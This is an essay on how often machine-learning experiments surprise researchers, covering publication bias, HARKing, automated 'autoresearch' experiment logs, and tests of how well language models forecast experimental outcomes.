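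### How surprises disappear

Researchers tend to test ideas they think will work, so a failure often surprises the person who proposed the experiment. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, gives a rare account of such failures. Lu, a physicist working with an AI research agent, took five ideas from physics for making language models smaller and expected most of them to succeed. One turned out to be equivalent to a method others had already published. Lu recorded predictions for the other four ideas before testing them, and shelved all four after the tests. For example, Lu predicted that rarer tokens would need more storage, with a correlation of at least 0.65, but the measured correlation was 0.016.

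The five ideas came from the same physical analogy, so one mistaken belief could produce several surprises. An outsider who thought the analogy far-fetched might not have been surprised. Of the 18 finished studies in Lu's full catalogue, 17 were negative, and someone who knew that record would probably expect the next idea to fail too.

Such failures often disappear before they reach a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2014 study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which Franco and colleagues found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results.

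HARKing, or forming the hypothesis after seeing the result, can also hide a surprise in a published paper. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a practice known as "grad student descent", in which graduate students try one modification after another until something beats the best existing score. Somebody then thinks of an explanation, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis that was tested successfully.

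It isn't clear how common HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is in machine learning. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which many admitted to it, and suggest a similar survey of machine-learning researchers. They note that HARKing in machine learning may also involve testing several ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. The resulting paper omits several failures and the researchers' doubt about which idea would work.

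Explanations given after a result can also become accepted theory. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it offered a loosely defined explanation of why it works, and later papers repeated this explanation as well-known fact, although some evidence suggested it was wrong. Once people believe such an explanation, hindsight bias can make the original result seem much more predictable than it was.

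### How surprises get exaggerated

Other pressures make the record look more surprising than the experiments were. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, machine learning reviewers highly value technical novelty, and papers often credit a complicated new design with gains that came from elsewhere. They cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of improvements attributed to new network designs had actually come from better hyperparameters. When every design was tuned equally carefully, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Few experts would be surprised that tuning helps, but crediting the gains to new designs makes them look like a series of discoveries.

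Weak baselines can make an ordinary result seem extraordinary. In McGreivy and Hakim's review, articles that made fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements than those with weak baselines. An expert who would be surprised by a thousandfold speed-up might find a sevenfold one plausible.

Researchers can get a similar effect by choosing what to measure after seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which models predict how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts only whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right nearly 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tries both and publishes the first has a much more striking result, even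 though neither model is very good at picking out the popular posts.

### One thousand invented experiments

To see how these pressures combine, suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments, and each one's chance of publication depends on which of the four kinds of result it produces.

| Kind of result | Experiments | Chance of publication | Published, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected positive | 250 | 20% | 50.0 |
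| Expected negative | 650 | 1% | 6.5 |
| Unexpected positive | 30 | 60% | 18.0 |
| Unexpected negative | 70 | 3% | 2.1 |
| All | 1,000 | | 76.6 |

Of the 1,000 experiments, 100 had surprising results, a true surprise rate of 10%. Of the 76.6 published results, 20.1 are surprising, or 26%. The published rate is higher because unexpected positive results get published so easily.

If researchers write up half of the published unexpected positives as though they had predicted them, nine of the 18 look expected, and the apparent surprise rate falls to 11.1 out of 76.6, or about 14%. This HARKing cancels most of the exaggeration, so a reader who took the record at face value would get nearly the right rate, but only because the two distortions offset each other.

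The outcome also depends on how optimistic the researchers were. Suppose they had expected success in another 230 of the experiments that failed. The results are the same, but 420 negatives are now expected and 300 unexpected, which raises the true surprise rate to 33%. The published record hardly changes, because 97% of the unexpected negatives never appear in print. With the same rewriting as before, it shows a surprise rate of about 22%, which is too low. The table below adds an intermediate case.

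| Unexpected negatives, out of 1,000 experiments | True surprise rate | Rate in an honestly written record | Rate if half of the unexpected positives are written up as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 140 | 17% | 28% | 17% |
| 300 | 33% | 33% | 22% |

Two of the apparent rates match the true one only by coincidence. In the first row, before any rewriting, a surprising result is 3.2 times as likely to be published as an expected one. This retention ratio for publication is about 1 in the last row.

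Readers of the published papers would struggle to tell which row applies. The share of positive results doesn't help much, since it is 89% in the first row and 84% in the last. They would need to know how many failed experiments the researchers had expected to succeed, and almost none of those experiments are in the papers.

The same record would mislead a forecaster who learned from it. In the example, 89% of published results are positive, but only 28% of the experiments succeeded. A forecaster who concluded that nearly every idea works and always predicted success would be wrong about 720 of the 1,000 experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI research systems have the same problem because their training data includes the filtered literature.

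Lee proposes testing this in medicine by asking language models how likely completed clinical trials were to succeed, given only the information available when the trials began. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but has not run the experiment. There is some evidence from chemistry that models can learn from failures. Lee cites a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues in which a language model made more accurate predictions when its training data included failed reactions.

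### Comparisons with fuller records

Researchers in some other fields have compared a filtered record with a fuller one. The best-known comparison uses Registered Reports, articles whose question and methods a journal reviews before anybody knows the results. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing whatever the outcome. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

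Those figures imply very strong selection for positive results. The odds of a positive result were 24 to 1 in the ordinary articles and about 0.8 to 1 in the Registered Reports. If both groups had tested equally promising hypotheses in the same way, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely as a negative one to reach the ordinary literature. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) cites an earlier study of 127 Registered Reports in biomedicine and psychology, which found a similar share of negative results, 61%.

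A second comparison concerns nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of 126 trials by two American nudge units, including unpublished ones. The average nudge in academic journals increased the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' records. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the interventions.

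Both comparisons measure selection on success or effect size, so neither gives a retention ratio for surprise in deep learning. The invented example shows that such selection can be only loosely connected to surprise. In the first row of the table, positive results were about 20 times as likely as negative ones to be in print, but surprising results were only 3.2 times as likely as expected ones. In the last row, positive results were still 13 times as likely as negative ones to be in print, but surprising results had almost no advantage over expected ones.

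The groups of studies also differ in ways other than the filter. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. The format also gives them much less reason to reanalyse the data until an effect appears, so some of the gap between 96% and 44% may come from fewer false positives. Scheel and colleagues mention both fewer false positives and reduced publication bias as plausible reasons for the gap. In machine learning, researchers can often try dozens of variants before they decide what the paper is about, so more of the filtering may happen before there is a study to register.

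Machine-learning researchers have tried a similar format on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a version in which researchers submit a plan without results and run the experiments after reviewers accept it. A computer vision trial in 2019 led to a larger one at NeurIPS in 2020. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published the 23 papers from the second trial in July 2021 as *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

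*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) said that the 2019 and 2021 preregistration workshops had seemingly not led to publications or changed what researchers do. The 2021 workshop did produce a volume, with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). But Karl and colleagues agree that preregistration hasn't caught on, and suspect that the field moves too fast and needs too much flexibility for it. A few dozen papers by volunteers are also too small and unusual a sample to show how often experiments in general surprise people.

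Preregistration may not suit every project either. In the dialogue *A Two-Sided Discussion*, one character observes that many projects begin with a gut feeling or curiosity about a model instead of a hypothesis. These projects have no expectation to record, so their results cannot contradict one.

Even researchers who record a plan may not stick to it. Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students fill in a preregistration form before building a model to predict depression in teenagers. They then asked the students what they would do if the model scored badly on the final test data, which researchers are supposed to use only once. Three of the six described steps that involved using the test data again, which could inflate the final score.

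When researchers register many specific predictions, readers can count the misses. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn to follow a girl's name with "she" and then stop doing so later in the same training run. They registered 42 predictions before looking at the relevant data. Twenty-two passed, 12 failed, and eight could not be scored because a measurement or an intervention hadn't worked properly. Of the predictions that could be scored, 35% failed.

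Li and Sreedhar had shown that they could destroy the rule by changing the examples that supported it, and one of their failed predictions was that adding enough supporting examples would restore it. No run met their standard for recovery, even when supporting examples were far more common than in the data where the rule normally survives. They present this asymmetry as one of their main findings, and without the list of predictions, a reader could easily assume that they had expected it. The 35% is still only a rough guide to surprise, because the predictions had no probabilities and one of them missed its threshold by just 0.008.

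## What do complete records of experiments show?

An AI agent can automatically log every experiment it runs, including failures that nobody would bother to write up. Several teams published such logs in 2026, the largest covering about 10,000 runs. These logs aren't limited to results that journals accepted or researchers remembered. They confirm that most changes to a training recipe fail, but few show how often results surprised anyone, because few include forecasts made before the runs.

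### The autoresearch loop

The best-known of these systems is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, explains that a person writes a page of instructions and then leaves the agent alone with two programs. The agent may not touch the first, which prepares the data and scores the model. It may change anything in the second, which trains a small language model. The agent then repeats four steps:

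1. It edits the training program, for example by halving the batch size.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the validation loss, in bits per byte of text.
4. It keeps the edit if the loss is the lowest so far, and otherwise reverts it.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy had already tuned the program well by hand, but Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, lists several things the agent caught that Karpathy had missed. For example, one group of parameters had no regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values.

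The success rate was higher in Karpathy's first public session, where Garry's List counts 83 experiments and 15 kept edits, or 18%. A short session may do better because the easiest improvements come first. The two counts may also use different standards, since an edit can beat the best score once without being a real improvement.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University published a larger log in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Their agents submitted 1,197 trials on three tasks and kept 45 (4%). Another 592 ran properly but brought no improvement, and the other 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. Excluding those 560, the agents kept 7% of trials.

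Most of these trials were attempts at Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for small language models. OpenAI's post *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights a handful of successful submissions that the company found "surprising and interesting". The log, by contrast, has 900 trials on the same task, of which 36 were improvements.

The failure rate also depends on who proposes the experiments. In a separate comparison on Parameter Golf, agents that could read the results of earlier trials found 16 improvements in 200 attempts, while agents that couldn't found three. Both versions had the same task, but Ning and colleagues ran each only once, so the exact ratio means little.

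### Whether the gains repeated

Karpathy's improvements, applied together, also sped up the training of a larger model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks how quickly people can train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests, attributes one record to a private version of autoresearch. The agent found its edits on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

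Karpathy trained the improved model five times, and it scored 0.2690 on average, above GPT-2's 0.2565. The repeats were necessary because scores vary a lot between runs. Seven identical runs of the previous record-holder scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677, and three failed to beat GPT-2.

We know less about the individual edits. adlrocha notes that some gains from one public session did not appear in the next, and that Karpathy called them "fragile". One of these gains came from a warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, and another came from only a new random seed.

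The loop will keep some useless edits even if it works exactly as designed. Suppose that no edit has any effect, and that scores differ only by noise. The loop keeps the k-th edit if its run is the best of the k + 1 runs so far, counting the original baseline. The probability of that is 1/(k + 1), so over 700 edits the expected number kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

An agent that achieved nothing could therefore report about six improvements after two days, or about four after 83 edits. So counting kept edits probably overstates how many of them help. For the 15 edits kept in the public session, the excess isn't necessarily four, because real improvements make it harder for a lucky run to set a record.

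*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, reports mistakes of this kind in a much larger log. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, made about 10,000 runs in a contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Claude Code got the count down to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. About 20 steps of that gain came from removing components that the agent had added earlier, some of which had been making the model worse.

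The agents also rejected some ideas without testing them fairly. They sometimes tried a new optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) without first finding a suitable learning rate for it, and Codex stopped some runs early. Prime Intellect doubts that the agents were right to abandon every idea they did. So even a complete log of experiments doesn't reliably show which ideas work.

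### Why a 97% failure rate is not a 97% surprise rate

Karpathy's agent failed in about 680 of 700 attempts, but a forecaster may have expected nearly all of those failures, as in the earlier example of ideas with a 10% chance of success. In the table below, which uses four invented forecasters, a result is surprising if the forecaster gave it a probability of 10% or less.

| Chance of success given to each edit | Surprising results | Surprise rate | Average surprisal, in bits |
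|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for every edit | 20 successes | 3% | 0.19 |
| 50% for every edit | None | 0% | 1.00 |
| 90% for every edit | 680 failures | 97% | 3.23 |
| 50% for 30 edits, of which 15 succeed, and 0.75% for the other 670, of which 5 succeed | 5 successes | 0.7% | 0.10 |

Even the successes only mildly surprise the first forecaster, who gives each of 700 edits a 3% chance of working and so expects about 21 to work. The forecaster can't predict which ones, but would not be astonished when 20 did. The third forecaster expects almost every idea to work, and so is surprised by nearly every result.

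The fourth forecaster knows something useful about the individual edits and could find 15 of the 20 improvements by running only 30 experiments. The log would look identical for all four forecasters, since the edits and the scores are the same.

An agent may try an edit that it expects to fail, because a five-minute experiment is worth running even if the chance of success is 3%. A researcher who needs a week and a large cluster for each experiment would be more selective, so failures would surprise them more often.

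### What a log has to contain

Measuring surprise requires a log with a forecast for each run and a timestamp showing that the forecast was written before the run. An entry might read "30% chance that halving the batch size lowers the loss; 80% range for the change in loss: −0.004 to +0.010". The log also needs a separate label for crashes and enough repeated runs to estimate the noise floor.

Most open logs are incomplete. Karpathy's public tool stores the version of the program, the loss, the memory used, whether the agent kept the edit, and a short description. Nanochat has another log, which documents what worked, what failed and why (Wang, 2026). Such explanations are useful, but hindsight may bias those written after the result is known.

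Some logs contain remarks about surprise but no measure of it. Karpathy got slightly better scores by feeding the training data to the model in a different order, which is described as "unexpected" on the nanochat leaderboard because the documents had already been shuffled. Marin reports that the best settings for AdamW, a standard optimiser, stayed "surprisingly stable" across three setups. Neither entry includes a probability, and neither project marks the results that nobody found surprising.

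In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) required an agent to record the reason, relevant literature, planned change and budget before each of about 100 experiments on image-recognition networks. If the agent had also recorded the expected result, the team could have measured surprise over ten weeks of research.

A record from Nvidia comes closer. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe 13 AI workers that spent nearly 12 days trying to set the parameters of a small language model without training it. The workers' posts usually contain both a predicted range for the score and the measured score. But each worker posted the two together after the run, so its posts don't prove that it chose the range beforehand.

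That record also shows that counting successes can mislead. Of 1,124 scored attempts, 232 (21%) set a new best, but the first 18 attempts achieved about 98% of the total improvement. The last new best improved on the previous one by only 0.0000003 bits per byte, far less than the difference in scores between types of chip.

In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA and had to predict a range for each program's score before each test. In five versions of the experiment, between 32% and 61% of the scores fell inside the predicted range. In four of the five, most of the scores outside the range were below it, so the agents were too optimistic.

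The agents were badly overconfident if they meant these as 90% ranges, but some versions were close to calibrated if they meant 50% ranges. The predictions did not improve over the course of a run, although the agents could see how their earlier ones had turned out. Smith used an older open model, GLM-4.7, and the agents weren't training neural networks, so the figures don't directly apply to deep learning. But the experiment does show that keeping a log with forecasts takes little effort.

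Two other projects record predictions about machine learning experiments. *Rehearse* (2026) adds a prediction step to an autoresearch loop. The agent proposes several edits, ranks them by predicted result, runs only the top one and stores the outcome. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. The *rTaste* dataset is public and, like some others, was built to test prediction.

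Human researchers have published only small logs of this kind, such as Lu's tests of ideas from physics and Li and Sreedhar's 42 predictions. An AI laboratory could learn much more by asking its staff to forecast the result of each job they submit, but the public records include no log of such forecasts.

### Comparisons that report every variant

Some studies avoid part of the filtering by testing many published ideas together and reporting all the results. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google put dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, into the same program and compared them on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Many that helped were minor or came from people who had used the same program.

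Narang and colleagues called it surprising that most of the changes failed. Each change had come from a paper that reported a benefit, so someone who trusted those papers would have predicted success, while someone who knew how often such gains fail to carry over would have predicted mostly failures. The next such comparison would probably be less surprising because of this study, even if just as many ideas failed.

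Kaiyue Wen and colleagues did something similar for optimisers in 2025. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned each of ten optimisers and compared them on models of four sizes. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

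A forecaster who believed the earlier papers would have correctly predicted that the best new optimisers beat AdamW, but would have been wrong about the size of the advantage. That error could change a decision, because a team might not switch optimisers for a 10% gain.

These comparisons include failures that the original papers left out, but they do not cover ordinary experiments. They include only published ideas, usually ones that had attracted some attention, so they omit ideas that failed too early to be published.

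### How much goes unrecorded

Most experiments at the largest AI companies never become public. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Experiments in the sense used here probably account for a large part of the rest, which also covers other research work.

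Smaller teams also use a lot of compute for experiments. Hugging Face used about 161,000 chip-hours for ablations and debugging on SmolLM3, compared with about 276,000 for the main training run. Unusually, the team then published a long account of what it had tried.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for roughly 1.7 million of Hugging Face's standard ablations, which took about 288 chip-hours each. OpenAI's experiments vary greatly in size and many are much larger, so the number it ran could be far lower. But the public logs together contain only tens of thousands of runs, nearly all of them tiny.

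Nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether their staff are surprised more or less often than the people who kept the public logs. Company staff have better records of earlier experiments, which should help them predict results, but they also work on larger models and newer methods, with which there is less experience.

### Online tests and biology laboratories

Two other fields have fuller records, and neither supports the idea that ordinary experiments nearly always turn out as expected.

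Large websites test changes with A/B tests, which show the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. Because software runs these tests, a company can easily count all of them. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved what they were meant to improve. Kohavi and Stefan Thomke later wrote that another third made no difference and the last third made things worse. They put the success rate at Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, at 10% to 20%.

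These are failure rates, like those in the autoresearch logs, but they may be better evidence of surprise. Engineers have to build a feature before they can test it, and they would seldom do so if they thought it had only a 3% chance of working. Many of the people behind the unsuccessful two-thirds must have expected their ideas to work. A manager who knew the overall record would have been surprised much less often. Without forecasts, we can't measure how often the engineers or such a manager would have been surprised.

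Kohavi and Thomke also describe a success that Microsoft nearly missed. An employee suggested a different way of displaying advert headlines on Bing. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. This was a decision-changing surprise, since the managers' judgement had kept the company from running the test. But it is a famous example, so it is weak evidence of how often managers give good ideas a low priority.

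The psychologist Kevin Dunbar and his colleagues came closer to measuring surprise by comparing experimental results with what scientists had expected. In the 1990s, Dunbar spent a year following four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their meetings and interviewing the scientists. More than half of the results were unexpected.

Dunbar's study is some of the best evidence that surprises are not rare. He followed the projects as they happened, so his record doesn't depend on what journals published or what the scientists remembered. The scientists were experts in their field doing their laboratories' ordinary work.

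There are reasons to expect a lower rate in deep learning. A contaminated sample or faulty reagent can spoil a biology experiment, and the scientists Dunbar studied often first blamed their methods when a result did not fit. They took the result more seriously if it kept happening. A training run has fewer hidden sources of error like these, and a researcher can usually repeat it with the same code and data. Dunbar's scientists also didn't give probabilities, so the count of unexpected results may include outcomes they had thought only slightly less likely than not.

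But these differences don't show that the rate in deep learning is close to zero. The claim that routine training experiments are almost always predictable needs evidence from deep learning, and the open logs mostly lack the forecasts required to test it.

### Experiments that nobody runs

Even a log of every run, with a forecast for each, would leave out experiments that nobody ran because the answer seemed obvious. Ning and colleagues similarly note that their own log covers the ideas that agents submitted but not all the ideas they considered.

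Good researchers prefer experiments whose results they can't predict. Suppose a team has 1,000 questions about its training recipe. It is 95% sure of the answer to 500 of them and 60% sure of the answer to the rest, and it is right as often as it expects. If the team runs experiments only on the uncertain questions, its forecasts will be wrong 40% of the time. Over all 1,000 questions, they would be wrong 22.5% of the time.

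A year later, the team has learned a lot. Given another 1,000 questions, it is 95% sure of its answers to 900 and 60% sure of its answers to the other 100. It runs experiments on those 100, and its forecasts are again wrong in 40% of them. The error rate in the log is unchanged, although the error rate over all 1,000 questions has fallen to 8.5%.

The same bias may have raised Dunbar's figure, since leading biologists have little reason to spend months confirming what they already know. It applies less to automated loops that need few resources per experiment, which run almost anything. *Rehearse* has a different bias because its agent runs only the edit it ranks highest, so the record omits the alternatives. *rTaste* avoids this by attempting every experiment the models proposed, but the models still chose what to propose.

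The open logs also contain many small changes to existing recipes. Autoresearch encourages this by reverting any edit that doesn't immediately improve the score, which rules out ideas that need several edits to work. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for cautious changes to a similar rule, and add that the agent became more cautious after a bold idea had failed. When Prime Intellect required its agents to propose novel ideas, none beat the baseline. A forecaster could have done well on that session by predicting failure every time, but would have learned little about predicting the rare idea that works.

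Most of the logged models are small enough to train in minutes or a few hours, so the logs can't include surprises that appear only in larger models. For example, the advantage of the new optimisers mostly disappears at 1.2 billion parameters, which runs on models with 100 million parameters would not have shown.

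## How well can results be predicted before the experiment is run?

Most experiment logs lack forecasts, but since 2025 several teams have asked forecasters to predict machine-learning results they had not seen. The best language models correctly predict the better of two options, or the direction of a change, in roughly 60% to 80% of cases. Human specialists did no better than chance in the one small test that included them. Language models do much better when they can read records of similar experiments, and small training runs can be used to forecast the results of large ones.

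### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared how well people and a language model predict experimental results. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, along with their benchmark results. The forecaster, human or model, read a summary of each idea with the results removed and predicted which idea did better on more of the benchmarks.

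For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of each topic's five researchers was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). A system combining a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with a tool for searching earlier papers was right on 29 (64.4%).

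Forty-five pairs is a small sample. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the system. If the two were equally good and made unrelated errors, a gap of at least seven pairs in either direction would appear about one time in six. The test is therefore weak evidence that the system beats experts, but better evidence that the experts were not very accurate, since even the top of their interval is below 70%.

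The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the score to 60%, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they chose the best experts using the same pairs used to score them, and the best of five coin-tossers on nine pairs would average about 69%, so the 60% isn't evidence of skill either.

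On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 got 52% before fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs. The team scored the models slightly more strictly than it scored the experts. It asked each model twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so 52% is not quite the same as chance.

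The team also made the test easier by removing ties and by taking both ideas in each pair from the same published paper. Papers usually report that their own method won, so a forecaster could do well just by spotting which method was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found the system about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They also had a language model suggest other superficial clues, such as how specialised an idea was, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a clue pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't. Clues like these may account for some of the 77% accuracy, but probably not most of it.

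A small test avoided the publication filter by using unpublished ideas. Researchers had implemented each idea, which took 103 hours on average, and compared it with a baseline. The system predicted the result correctly for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), with an interval from 47% to 78%. Because the interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, it is still unclear whether the system can predict the results of unpublished ideas.

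In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed language models pairs of finished programs, rather than summaries, and asked which program would perform better. The 18,438 pairs came from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time, while a rule that always chose the more complicated program got 50.8%. The team had discarded ambiguous pairs, so accuracy on all pairs would probably be lower. In a smaller comparison, adding a written description of the dataset to the code raised accuracy from 57% to 61%.

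### Predicting the direction and size of a change

Bansal and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the score itself, rather than only which of two options would do better, in a test of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight line relating predictions to outcomes accounts for about half the variation in outcomes. If predictions and outcomes are bell-shaped, a team that always ran the idea the model rated highest would on average get √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available.

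This accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on the program that detects toxic comments but only 0.39 on the one that identifies dog breeds.

The 82% also depends on an unusual mixture of experiments. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked the proposing models to aim half of their ideas at improving the score and the other half at worsening it in a plausible way. The reported success rates imply that about 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would have been right about 57% of the time. The mixture may also have made it easier to predict whether a change would help, because deliberately harmful ideas may be easier to tell from good ones than sincere proposals are from each other.

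The proposals are a second set of forecasts, because a model asked to improve the score presumably proposes changes it predicts will help. Claude Fable 5.1's proposals improved the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%.

### Do models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model they tested underestimates large changes. They plotted predicted changes against actual ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions matched the size of the actual changes on average. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so it predicted improvements of about 1.2 standard deviations for changes that actually improved the score by 2.

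But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1 on this plot. Suppose each change's effect is the sum of two equally variable parts, one the forecaster can foresee and one nobody can. The best forecast is the first part alone. The changes that turn out best will usually have been lucky in the second part, so the forecasts for them will average only half the actual effect. The forecaster can't fix this by predicting bigger effects, because nobody can know in advance which changes will be lucky. Luck of this kind is also why striking first results can shrink when repeated.

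To test for underestimation, one has to start from the prediction and ask what happened on average. That means fitting the line the other way round, with outcomes as a function of predictions. If r is the correlation, and s_p and s_a are the standard deviations of the predicted and actual changes, the two slopes are

slope of predictions on outcomes = r × s_p / s_a

slope of outcomes on predictions = r × s_a / s_p

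Multiplying them gives r², which is R² here. The second slope is therefore R² divided by the first:

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

If a forecaster is calibrated, regressing actual changes on predicted changes gives a slope of 1, and regressing predicted changes on actual changes gives a slope equal to R². For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49, but the slope of predicted on actual changes is 0.61. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. Its predictions were therefore slightly too extreme, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. The other four models show the same pattern.

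| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The first slope is even more misleading because Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once. Random variation in the outcomes flattens that slope but does not bias the second. The values in the last column are still somewhat uncertain, because they come from rounded figures that pool eight very different tasks. Without the individual data points, we can't rule out a true value of 1 for Opus 5.5.

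A team deciding what to run has the prediction but not the outcome, so it needs the second slope. If it scaled the predictions up because it believed that models underestimate large changes, it would make them less accurate. These figures suggest that shrinking Opus 5.5's predictions by about a fifth would improve them.

### What records of earlier experiments add

The models in that test saw the current program and its score but no earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much records of earlier experiments help. They collected 2,653 records, which had taken about 172,000 H100-hours to produce, from nine research set-ups. Some set-ups involved training small language models from scratch, while others involved training a larger model to write code or making a finished model run faster.

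Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes whose results it hadn't seen. The main measure was *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the predictions put the changes in the right order and 0 if the order is unrelated to the results. Across five set-ups, the average rank correlation was 0.506 without records and 0.774 with records from the same set-up. If predictions and results are bell-shaped, the share of pairs of changes in the wrong order fell from about 32% to 21%.

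Records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models on one set-up, and the worst model with records scored 0.64, slightly above the best model without them (0.62). More reasoning didn't make up for missing records. Opus 5 scored at most 0.65 without records, however long it reasoned, but 0.89 with records at the lowest reasoning setting.

How much forecasts could still improve depends on the set-up. In one that trained a model to solve competition mathematics, access to records reduced the forecaster's average error from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points. Twenty-one repeats of the unchanged recipe had a standard deviation of 0.59 points, so even a perfect forecaster would be off by about 0.47 points on average, and about half of the remaining error may be noise. In another set-up, which trained a model with 100 million parameters, the average error with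 records was 0.020 bits per byte, but repeats varied by only about 0.005, so most of that error could in principle be avoided.

Records from other set-ups helped less. Across five set-ups for training language models, these records raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 but reduced the average error by only 7%. In two of the five, the improvement in ranking was within the margin of error.

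Such records can mislead. The optimiser Muon had improved several of the models in the records. A simple statistical method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a fifth model by 0.018 bits per byte. But that model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

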